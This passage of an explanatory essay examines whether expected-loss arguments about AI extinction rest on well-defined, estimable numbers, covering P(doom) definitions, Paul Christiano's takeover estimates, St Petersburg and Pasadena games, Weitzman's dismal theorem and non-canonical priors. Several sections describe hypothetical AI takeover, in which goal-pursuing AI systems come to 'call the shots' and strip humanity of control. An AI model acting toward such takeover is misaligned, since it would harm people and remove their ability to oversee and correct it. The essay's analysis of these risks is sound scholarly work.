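# Are the probabilities and losses in AI extinction arguments well-defined, and can they be estimated?

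## What the argument claims and which numbers it needs

Some researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could drive humanity extinct, or permanently end its control over its own future, and that reducing this risk deserves priority over many more familiar problems. Their arguments often rely on expected loss, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore outweigh a near certainty of a modest one. Insurers and safety engineers reason the same way about fires and dam failures. Critics doubt that the method works for an event that has never happened and to which informed people assign probabilities from near zero to near one. Some of them also doubt that the resulting number has any meaning.

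### The form of the argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI could bring about some endpoint E, such as human extinction.
2. E has a probability, P(E), of happening by a stated date.
3. If E happens, the loss L is very large.
4. Some action, such as slowing AI development or paying for more safety research, would lower P(E).
5. People should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, counting what the action itself costs.

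It follows that people should take the action if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. The probability and the loss combine in a short equation, in which square brackets mean "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given that":

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

The expected loss equals the probability of the endpoint times the average loss if the endpoint occurs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, likewise define the risk from a threat as its probability times its expected severity. They point out that the probability alone determines the risk only if the severity is fixed, for example at human extinction.

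The equation holds only if there is no loss when E does not happen and the average loss is finite. The full identity has a further term, P(not E) × E[L | not E], which the short form drops. Anyone who takes E to be extinction therefore leaves out the loss in a world where people survive under permanent AI rule. Some critics also argue that with stakes this large, the average loss need not be finite.

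L needs a reference point too, because a loss is always measured relative to something. Theorists have usually compared an AI agent's performance with the best possible performance, so an agent that does some good, but less than it could have, still counts as having a loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) instead proposes a baseline value that separates agents that do harm from agents that only fall short of the best. One can likewise measure the loss from extinction against the lives people would otherwise have led, or against the best future humanity might have reached. Using the best future could make the loss vastly larger.

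### What an action changes

Even an agreed value of P(E) would not settle what anyone should do. Write P₀ for the probability of the endpoint without the action and P₁ for the probability with it. If the action leaves the severity of the endpoint unchanged, its benefit is

(P₀ − P₁) × E[L | E]

Suppose that one programme cuts a risk from 20% to 19.9% and another cuts an equally severe risk from 2% to 1%. The second cut is worth ten times as much, although it starts from a smaller risk. The starting level matters mainly because it limits how much risk an action can remove. Someone who puts P(E) at 20% may therefore reject a policy as useless, while someone who puts it at 2% supports it.

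In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention. Jones adds that the amount worth spending depends on how effective the spending is. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same valuation would support $10,000 per person.

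P₀ also requires a baseline, a description of what would happen without the action. Beard and colleagues assume "business as usual", in which people keep mitigating a risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect this overstates the danger because it leaves out future technologies and policies, though they acknowledge that economic development can make global systems more fragile. They also note that an assessment can change the risk it describes, since people who take a threat more seriously may work harder to prevent it.

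Many forecasters instead give an overall probability, which averages over everything that governments and companies might do. This is a poor baseline for measuring a policy's effect. If the risk is 30% without a treaty and 10% with one, and the treaty has an even chance of adoption, the overall probability is 20%. A reader who compares that 20% with the 10% will credit the treaty with only half its effect, because the overall figure already includes the chance that it is adopted.

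### Two readings of probability

Statisticians and philosophers read a statement such as "P(E) is 10%" in two main ways. On the frequency reading, it describes how often something happens over many similar cases, and is estimated by counting. On the credence reading, it describes how strongly a person believes the event will happen. The person starts from a prior probability and revises it by Bayes' theorem, which gives how far each new piece of evidence should shift the belief. According to Beard and colleagues, credences dominate the study of existential risk, while frequencies are more common in public health. They add that people who state a credence have to set out their reasons, which lets others challenge the credence.

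There are no past AI extinctions to count, so a frequency reading of the probability requires choosing a set of other past cases to stand in for them. A credence reading can supply a number, but that number is one person's degree of belief, and two people can have different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake. People who start from different priors tend to converge as evidence comes in, but evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the prior carries disproportionate weight, as Beard and colleagues warn.

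### Three complaints about the number

Critics object to the numbers in several ways that need quite different answers, though debates often conflate them. One objection is that the quantity has no unique value. For example, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. Stating the question more exactly solves this problem. Some critics of the AI argument go further and hold that the expected loss is not well-defined, meaning that it would lack a single value even after someone had specified the event, the probabilities and the losses.

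A quantity may instead have a value that the evidence is too weak to determine. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared two estimates of how often the Earth suffers a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859. Beard and colleagues quote his conclusion that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Such storms presumably have some long-run rate, but the record is too short to determine it. Using an explicit model does not always make estimates agree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than ten million even though both used the same simple model.

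The mildest objection is that the quantity can be estimated, but not well enough to act on. Whether an estimate is good enough depends on the decision. If a couple can hire a $2,000 tent to prevent a $5,000 loss from rain at their wedding, the tent is worth hiring only if the chance of rain is above 40%. A forecast of between 20% and 60% doesn't settle that decision, but it would be enough to justify buying a $100 tarpaulin that did the same job.

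Answering one objection can leave the others unanswered. For example, defining the endpoint exactly removes an ambiguity but adds no evidence about how likely the endpoint is. Defenders often say that people have to choose anyway. That reply has some force against the objection that the estimates are rough, but much less against the objection that there is no value to estimate.

### P(doom) and its endpoints

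People discussing AI usually call the probability in the argument P(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the end of the world from any cause. AI researchers later adopted the term, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger from AI.

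People use "p(doom)" to mean several different probabilities. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists some of them: the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), or soon after someone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond them). People also disagree about these probabilities for different reasons. For a short deadline, the disagreement may be largely about whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence at all. If one assumes superintelligence from the start, that question no longer matters, and the main question is how hard superintelligence would be to control.

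"Doom" can mean several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential outcomes as those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. These include totalitarian rule that cannot be removed, but not catastrophes that allow recovery.

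| Endpoint | What has happened | Are people still alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No member of *Homo sapiens* remains | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Civilisation has lost for good the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future | Possibly |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity has lost for good any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course | Possibly, and even in prosperity |
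| Permanent totalitarian rule | A stable regime holds power and nobody can remove it | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | Harm has reached about 10% of the world's population, and recovery remains possible | Yes |

Some forecasting studies define catastrophe by deaths instead, and draw the line at more than 10% of all people within five years.

Arguments for these endpoints need different evidence. People live in many places and varied circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, could happen without any disaster if people gradually hand over decisions and later find they cannot reverse the handover. The post *taboo p doom* argues that extinction and disempowerment plausibly require different preventive measures, and that their prior probabilities should differ too. A commenter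 on the post notes that "P(doom)" can also suggest the probability that disaster is already inevitable.

One person can give very different probabilities depending on how the outcome is defined. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. He put the probability that humanity in some way irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Any of these could be reported as his P(doom). Broader outcomes have higher probabilities and usually lower average losses, so the probability and the loss in the equation must refer to the same outcome. Multiplying Christiano's 22% for takeover by the loss from most humans dying would give twice the expected loss that his 11% for those deaths supports.

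Different definitions of P(doom) can also make people appear to disagree when they agree. A reader replying to King imagined two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. One reports a P(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and the other reports 5%, meaning extinction. The first then wrongly concludes that the second expects humans to stay in charge.

### "High risk" within three years

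A forecast of AI takeover has to specify a numerical probability, a deadline, what would count as a takeover, and what to assume about efforts to prevent it. In November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Of these four things, his warning specifies only the deadline.

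Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes more of the lecture, which fills some of these gaps. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition doesn't require deaths, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition. He put the probability of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but said that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even so.

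A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described the danger over one year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned the comparison between 10% and 1% into a point estimate. Christiano's words would fit any figure closer to 10% than to 1%, which means anything above roughly 3% if closeness is measured by ratio.

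The one-year and three-year figures can be consistent because the 50% risk over three years assumes development at top speed and the 10% risk over one year does not. Christiano also said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year. Without these differences the figures would conflict, since a steady risk of 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years, and reaching 50% would take about 21% a year.

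The expected-loss argument also needs an estimate of how bad life under AI control would be, because a takeover might leave most people alive. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. His coin flip is a rough estimate of the risk at full speed, but the case for such a pause also needs an estimate of the risk with the pause in place.

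## The view that the expected loss has no definite value

An expected loss is a sum, and some sums have no definite value even when every term is known. The total may grow without limit, or it may depend on the order of the terms. A critic who showed that the AI argument rests on such a sum would not need to dispute anyone's estimates, because better estimates would not give the sum a value.

### Two coin games

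The oldest example is a gambling problem that Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713 and his cousin Daniel later presented to the academy of sciences in St Petersburg. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, give the original rules. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. In the usual modern version the prize for a first head on toss n is 2ⁿ units. That outcome has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds exactly one unit to the expectation:

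(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A player who maximises expected winnings should pay any finite price for a ticket, although the chance of winning more than 1,000 units is about 1 in 500.

Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If the value of a prize is its logarithm, the modern game is worth the same as a sure prize of 4 units. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed that this fix works only for that schedule of prizes. If the prize on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its logarithm is 2ⁿ and the game's expected value is infinite again. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that Menger's result covers every unbounded utility function. A utility function is a numerical scale of how good or bad outcomes are, and it is unbounded if the numbers have no limit.

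Accepting infinity as the value of the game creates a difficulty, because infinite values do not rank options. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, cite the "Petrograd" game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin falls. It looks better, but its expected value is also infinite. The formula for the benefit of an action, (P₀ − P₁) × E[L | E], has the same problem. If the average loss is infinite, cutting the risk from 20% to 19.9% and cutting it from 2% to 1% both have an infinite benefit, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the second, larger cut.

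Comparing the options outcome by outcome sometimes helps. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game in every outcome, so the average difference is one unit. This doesn't work for two St Petersburg games played with separate coins. The player should want to swap any finite prize from the first game for a play of the second, even though the two games were equally good before anyone tossed a coin.

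Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, devised a game with a worse defect. In their Pasadena game, rewards alternate with penalties. A first head on toss n brings a reward of 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and a penalty of the same size if n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the alternating harmonic series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … ≈ 0.69

If one instead takes two rewards for every penalty, the same terms give a different total:

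(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + … ≈ 1.04

This is possible because the rewards alone add up to infinity, and so do the penalties alone. One can reach a total of 100 by adding rewards until the sum passes 100, then penalties until it drops below, then rewards again. The terms keep shrinking, so the sum approaches 100, and the same method works for any other number. The player's prospects don't depend on the order in which the terms are listed, even though the order of the tosses may look like the natural one.

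Philosophers disagree about what follows. Mark Colyvan argued that the question of whether to play is ill-posed, and Hájek and Nover reply in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that it is a good question which decision theory fails to answer. *Putting Expectations in Order* argues instead that decision theory gives several conflicting answers because it is sensitive to order, as it should be. Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing such a game at the amount its average payoff would very probably approach over many plays. That is a sensible price for a casino, which hosts many plays, but humanity will not get many attempts at building superintelligence. The usual axioms of rational choice do not settle the matter either, since Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite price for the Pasadena game, or for the St Petersburg game, is consistent with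 them.

A decision about AI would resemble the Pasadena game if the possible gains and harms were both unlimited, and if their probabilities shrank so slowly that the probability-weighted sum on each side was infinite. The expected value of building AI would then be undefined. Unlimited gains would also mean that there is no best possible future to measure losses from. If there were one, no loss measured from it would be negative, and a sum without negative terms has the same total in any order, though the total may be infinite.

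### Fat tails and ceilings

Ordinary statistical models of disasters can also have infinite averages. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is (x_m/x)^α. Here x_m is the smallest loss that counts, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average loss is

α × x_m / (α − 1)

if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. As α falls towards 1, more and more of the average comes from very rare events.

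| Exponent α | Average loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Chance of a loss over 1,000 times the smallest | Share of the average that comes from such losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Not defined |

With an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1 in 2,000 disasters account for half of the average. A record of 500 disasters would probably contain none of these, so its average would be far too low. The true average still has a definite value, but it is hard to estimate. At an exponent of 1 or below, there is no finite average.

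A ceiling on the loss removes the infinity. Suppose that a disaster kills at least 1,000 people, that α is 1, and that no disaster can kill more than the 8 billion people alive, so that any larger figure from the formula counts as 8 billion. The average is then

1,000 × (1 + ln 8,000,000) ≈ 16,900 deaths

The chance of reaching the ceiling is 1 in 8 million, and those cases contribute only 1,000 of the average of 16,900 deaths. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold would add 6,900 deaths to the average. The ceiling matters much more with a fatter tail. If α is 0.5, the average is about 5.7 million deaths, and raising the ceiling a thousandfold would multiply that average by about 32.

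A physical cap on the loss guarantees that the expected loss is finite, but sometimes the expected loss depends largely on where the cap is set. The cap is clear for deaths among people now alive. People who also count everyone who would never be born need a far higher cap, and they may have little idea where to set it.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known claim that expected-value reasoning could fail for a real threat comes from the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called a "dismal theorem" about how much consumption people should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in a future that may be catastrophic.

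1. Let C be future consumption, with present consumption set at 1. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people, and Weitzman takes its worth to be C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who live on a tenth of today's consumption.
2. Let Y be the logarithm of C, which measures growth. The price that people should pay now for one sure unit later is β × E[e^(−ηY)], where β is a discount for time.
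3. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, this price is finite. In the bad tail, the probabilities fall faster than the worth of an extra unit rises.
4. Nobody knows the spread. People have to infer it from a finite number of observations, starting from a prior that gives some weight to very large values.
5. Averaging bell curves over all the possible spreads produces a curve with fatter tails, known as Student's t. Its probabilities fall only as a power of Y.
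6. As Y falls, the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them changes the result. The theorem also covers many distributions other than the bell curve. Weitzman argues more generally that people learn from experience mostly about the middle of a distribution, while the price depends on its tail.

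Weitzman himself restores a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, which he ties to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. With η at 2, a valuation of 100 times present consumption per head puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a valuation of 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1%. As the valuation rises, the price of a unit of future consumption rises without limit. He grants that adding a bound of this kind removes the infinity, but he objects that the answer then depends on a bound that nobody knows how to set.

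### Replies from economists

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, criticized Weitzman's utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that could destroy the Earth unless people spend $10 trillion to deflect it. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay however unlikely the impact is, even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of catastrophe when prevention is extremely expensive. Nordhaus therefore suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

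He also checked whether the distribution of economic disasters has a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Using output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2 for large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. By his calculation, an exponent of 3 would give an infinite result only if η were at least 4, twice the value Weitzman uses. These estimates are useful evidence about wars and depressions but much weaker evidence about extinction, because every disaster in the data left survivors in the country and a functioning world outside it.

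Nordhaus's most useful point for the AI argument is that the theorem does not account for policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would add the same infinite loss under every policy, so they should not affect the choice between policies. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the tail outweighs everything else, though he listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify watching for one.

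Robert Pindyck assumed a limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth. Millner reports that Pindyck found people may then prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one, depending on the limit. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't show that a risk deserves more money.

Other economists objected that an infinite price for the first unit means only that people should set something aside. Each further unit is worth less, so the best total amount is finite. Millner confirms the mathematics but notes that it assumes the savings are certain to reach the future. If a catastrophe could also destroy the savings, the infinity can return. He is more sympathetic to doubts about the fat tail, which depends on the choice of prior, since another standard rule for representing ignorance gives a thin tail. But he adds that the shape of the tail hardly matters if consumption could reach zero, because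 with η at 1 or more, any positive chance of that makes expected welfare infinitely bad.

Millner thinks the weak point is the utility function. He replaces it with a similar function under which zero consumption is only finitely bad, and gets finite answers even with fat tails. He also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which shows that if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, sufficiently rare events cannot reverse the ranking.

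This repair leaves an ethical question open. In Millner's example, someone has to choose a parameter, and changing it from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of a future unit by a factor of about 100 million. Millner also shows that society's total can be infinite even when each person's utility has a limit, if some people are extremely averse to risk. Weitzman's equation in effect measures the average welfare of whoever is alive, so it does not represent a fall in population. To apply the theorem to human extinction, one would first have to decide how much the missing people count.

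### Priors over every possibility

An infinity can also come from the range of hypotheses a person takes seriously. AI theorists often study an idealised agent with a universal prior, which gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that when such an agent has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

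The proof compares the size of the outcomes with their probabilities. It defines B(x) as the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs, in an ordered list of all computer programs. No program can compute B, and B repeatedly exceeds every function that a program can compute. The prior's probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink as fast as B grows. For infinitely many hypotheses, the size of the utility is therefore at least one divided by the probability. Each of these hypotheses contributes at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1 if the utility is negative, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

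De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility function depends on everything it will ever perceive. If utility has no upper limit in the required computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result: let utility depend on something other than perceptions, use a utility function that no program can compute, consider fewer hypotheses, or bound the utility function. He calls the last perhaps the simplest.

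The theorems show that an agent with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every possibility, has no definite expected loss if losses have no upper limit. People do not use universal priors, so the theorems do not show that any actual forecast of AI risk is meaningless.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, illustrates the same mismatch. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return, perhaps by magic. The victim thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the promise is true. If the wallet is worth one unit, a promise of 10¹⁶ units makes handing it over worth ten units on average. If the victim refuses, the stranger can promise a larger reward.

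The victim is safe if their credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. That seems reasonable for promises of money, since bigger promises are usually less credible. But a short sentence can name a number of almost any size, and a universal prior gives a fair amount of weight to whatever has a short description. Credence can therefore fall more slowly than the promise grows, and De Blanc's proof relies on this.

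### A paradox about tiny probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing such gambles, though a natural response, is harder than it looks. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

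All three possible responses are unattractive. The first is to be reckless and take every swap, which means giving up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a great enough one. The second is to be timid and stop at some point, refusing even an unlimited improvement in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The third is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The paradox also works for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

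Beckstead and Thomas also show that giving up expected utility does not by itself solve the problem. For anyone who is reckless, for whatever reason, one can construct a version of the St Petersburg game that creates a dilemma. They must either rate the game above every one of its possible prizes or violate an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

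### The price of each repair

Bounded utility is the cleanest solution, since it removes every infinity described so far, but it has a drawback near the bound. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to the maximum possible value. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but makes the misery on tails a second longer. A person with bounded utility may have to choose the first bet, because the extra second of misery outweighs the added value of a reward 10⁷⁰ times as long.

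How close the world is to the bound can also depend on events that nobody can influence. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that bounds on badness are even harder to accept, because an additional year of a bad life does not seem less bad when many others have come before it. A lower bound implies that, beyond some point, further deaths barely make a catastrophe worse.

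Another repair is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and philosophers now call it Nicolausian discounting. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but it covers countless slightly different lives, each extremely improbable. A person who considered each life separately would ignore them all. Similarly, someone who divided an AI catastrophe into a thousand detailed scenarios, each below the threshold, could dismiss a danger that was well above the threshold as a whole.

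Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of a distribution, except to break ties. This removes the dependence on description, but it treats chances just above and just below the threshold very differently. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls a trillionth of a percent short of the threshold is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Discounting small probabilities does stop the mugger, but it may not remove concern for the distant future. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that the case for giving the distant future priority survives such discounting.

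A third approach compares options without averaging. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. This rule ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg, but it can't rank the options in most real choices. A safety programme with a certain cost and an uncertain benefit doesn't dominate doing nothing, since doing nothing turns out better if the catastrophe was never going to happen. Doing nothing doesn't dominate the programme either. Stochastic dominance can rule out a policy that is worse at every level, but it can't determine how much to pay for a lower risk.

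### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers would rather keep unbounded value and accept the gambles. Their view is called fanaticism, and it is nearly the same as recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. A summary of *In Defence of Fanaticism* gives the main argument, with numbers close to those in the devil example. The argument starts with saving some lives for certain. Each step then lowers the probability of success by about one part in a million and greatly increases the number of lives saved. If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then a minute chance of saving enough lives is better than saving some lives for certain.

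Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, adds that rejecting the conclusion has several unwelcome consequences. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on remote events that their choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Often they must also refuse to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. These are serious difficulties, but they support fanaticism only if its own difficulties are smaller, and Wilkinson's opponents can point to the St Petersburg problems.

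They can also point to infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any sure benefit, then the same chance of an endless life is too. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless person must prefer any non-zero chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Someone who argued for AI safety on these grounds would therefore have to put even a wildly improbable route to eternal life ahead of preventing extinction.

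In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) looks for a position between the two. He argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. An argument for fanaticism needs more contentious premises. According to a summary of the paper, he thinks sceptics should adopt permissivism, the view that a person need not prefer either the long shot or the sure thing. On that view, the enormous value of humanity's future could make it rationally permissible, but not required, to spend heavily on a tiny reduction in risk.

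### Which AI arguments the results reach

None of these results affects an argument with a finite loss. If the endpoint is the death of all 8 billion people alive and its probability is 1%, the expected loss, counted in deaths, is 80 million. Critics can dispute the 1%, but the product has only one value. The same is true of Jones's calculation, which puts a finite price on each life. The expected loss also has a definite value if the severity of the endpoint varies within limits. If a catastrophe has a 1% probability and would kill between 10% and 100% of people, the expected number of deaths is between 8 million and 80 million, however fat the tail is within that range. The results don't affect P(doom) either, since a probability can have a value between 0 and 1 even if the losses are infinite.

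The results do apply to arguments that count all the value humanity's descendants might create and put no limit on it. The expected loss is then finite only if the probabilities of ever larger futures shrink fast enough, and anyone who makes the argument has to defend that assumption. Physical limits on matter and energy would cap the loss, but only for someone certain of those limits. Someone who gives some credence to physics that allows futures of unlimited size may face the same divergent sum. The problem is worse for arguments that weigh unlimited gains from AI against unlimited harms, because their total may depend on the order in which the terms are added, as in the Pasadena game.

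Fat tails leave the expected loss without a finite value only if the loss has no upper limit and the tail exponent is 1 or less, or if the end of consumption counts as infinitely bad. Otherwise the expected loss is finite, though a fat tail makes it hard to estimate. The dispute over fanaticism is relevant to arguments that rely on a tiny probability, or on a tiny reduction in a larger one. Whether the case for reducing AI risk relies on either is a separate question.

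## The view that no single probability of doom exists

A critic can accept that infinite losses do not change P(doom) and still deny that the evidence supports one value over another. E.G. Blee-Goldman does so in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published on LessWrong in February 2026.

Blee-Goldman calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth qualifies, although nobody has ever seen such an impact. Astronomers keep measuring orbits, each measurement bears directly on the chance of a collision, and people who started with different guesses end up with similar estimates. Blee-Goldman thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because present evidence cannot settle which framework is right and because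 some common definitions of the catastrophe describe an event that nobody could ever confirm.

The essay assumes a forecaster with unlimited computing power and flawless logic, so neither reason depends on human limitations. The essay also does not rely on the more familiar objection that unprecedented events have no reference class.

### Evidence that fits both frameworks

The argument about evidence starts from Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The odds on one framework against another are its probability divided by the other's, and new evidence changes them as follows:

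posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If two frameworks predict the same observations, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of such evidence changes the odds between them. Blee-Goldman calls this evidential screening. For example, another year without a disaster fits both the theory that AI will destroy humanity later and the theory that it never will.

Suppose that framework H gives a 90% probability of catastrophe and framework L gives 1%. Ann thinks H is 80% likely to be the right framework, and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. Their overall probabilities are

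Ann: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 1%) ≈ 72%

Ben: (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 1%) ≈ 19%

Evidence that is 100 times as likely under L as under H changes Ann's odds on H from 4:1 to 4:100 and lowers her probability of catastrophe to 4.4%. Ben's falls to 1.2%.

| What Ann and Ben learn | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates H from L | 72% | 19% |
| Evidence 100 times likelier under L | 4.4% | 1.2% |
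| Evidence 10,000 times likelier under L | 1.04% | 1.00% |
| Evidence 100 times likelier under H | 90% | 87% |

Evidence of 100 to 1 in favour of L narrows the gap from 53 percentage points to 3. But Ann's figure is still 3.6 times Ben's, compared with 3.8 times at the start. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so her expected loss would also be 3.6 times his. It takes much stronger evidence to bring that ratio close to 1.

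In this example, the expected loss is well-defined for both Ann and Ben, but its value is different for each. If H and L predict the same present, a third person can't use the evidence to choose between Ann's value and Ben's.

### Frameworks as programming languages

Blee-Goldman uses Solomonoff induction to explain where such different priors come from. This idealised method of prediction is built on a universal prior, the kind used in de Blanc's theorems. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior weight for every extra bit of length. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The same concept can take a few bits to express in a language with a built-in command for it and pages to define in another.

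The essay likens a person's framework to a programming language, and uses a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its example. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's reasoning is that of a cult. A catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals might take few bits to describe in a language suited to Yudkowsky's concepts but many in one suited to Bostrom's, where a future in which institutions keep AI in check might take few. Blee-Goldman presents this as an illustration, and nobody has written either view as a program.

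Any program in one language will run in another if one adds a translator of fixed length. This result, the invariance theorem, limits how far two languages can disagree about prior odds. Within that limit, the disagreement can be large. Take a symmetric case in which one language makes H shorter than L by d bits, the other makes L shorter than H by d bits, and no other hypothesis matters. If the evidence can change the odds by at most k bits, meaning a factor of 2ᵏ, and k is smaller than d, the two probabilities of catastrophe differ by at least

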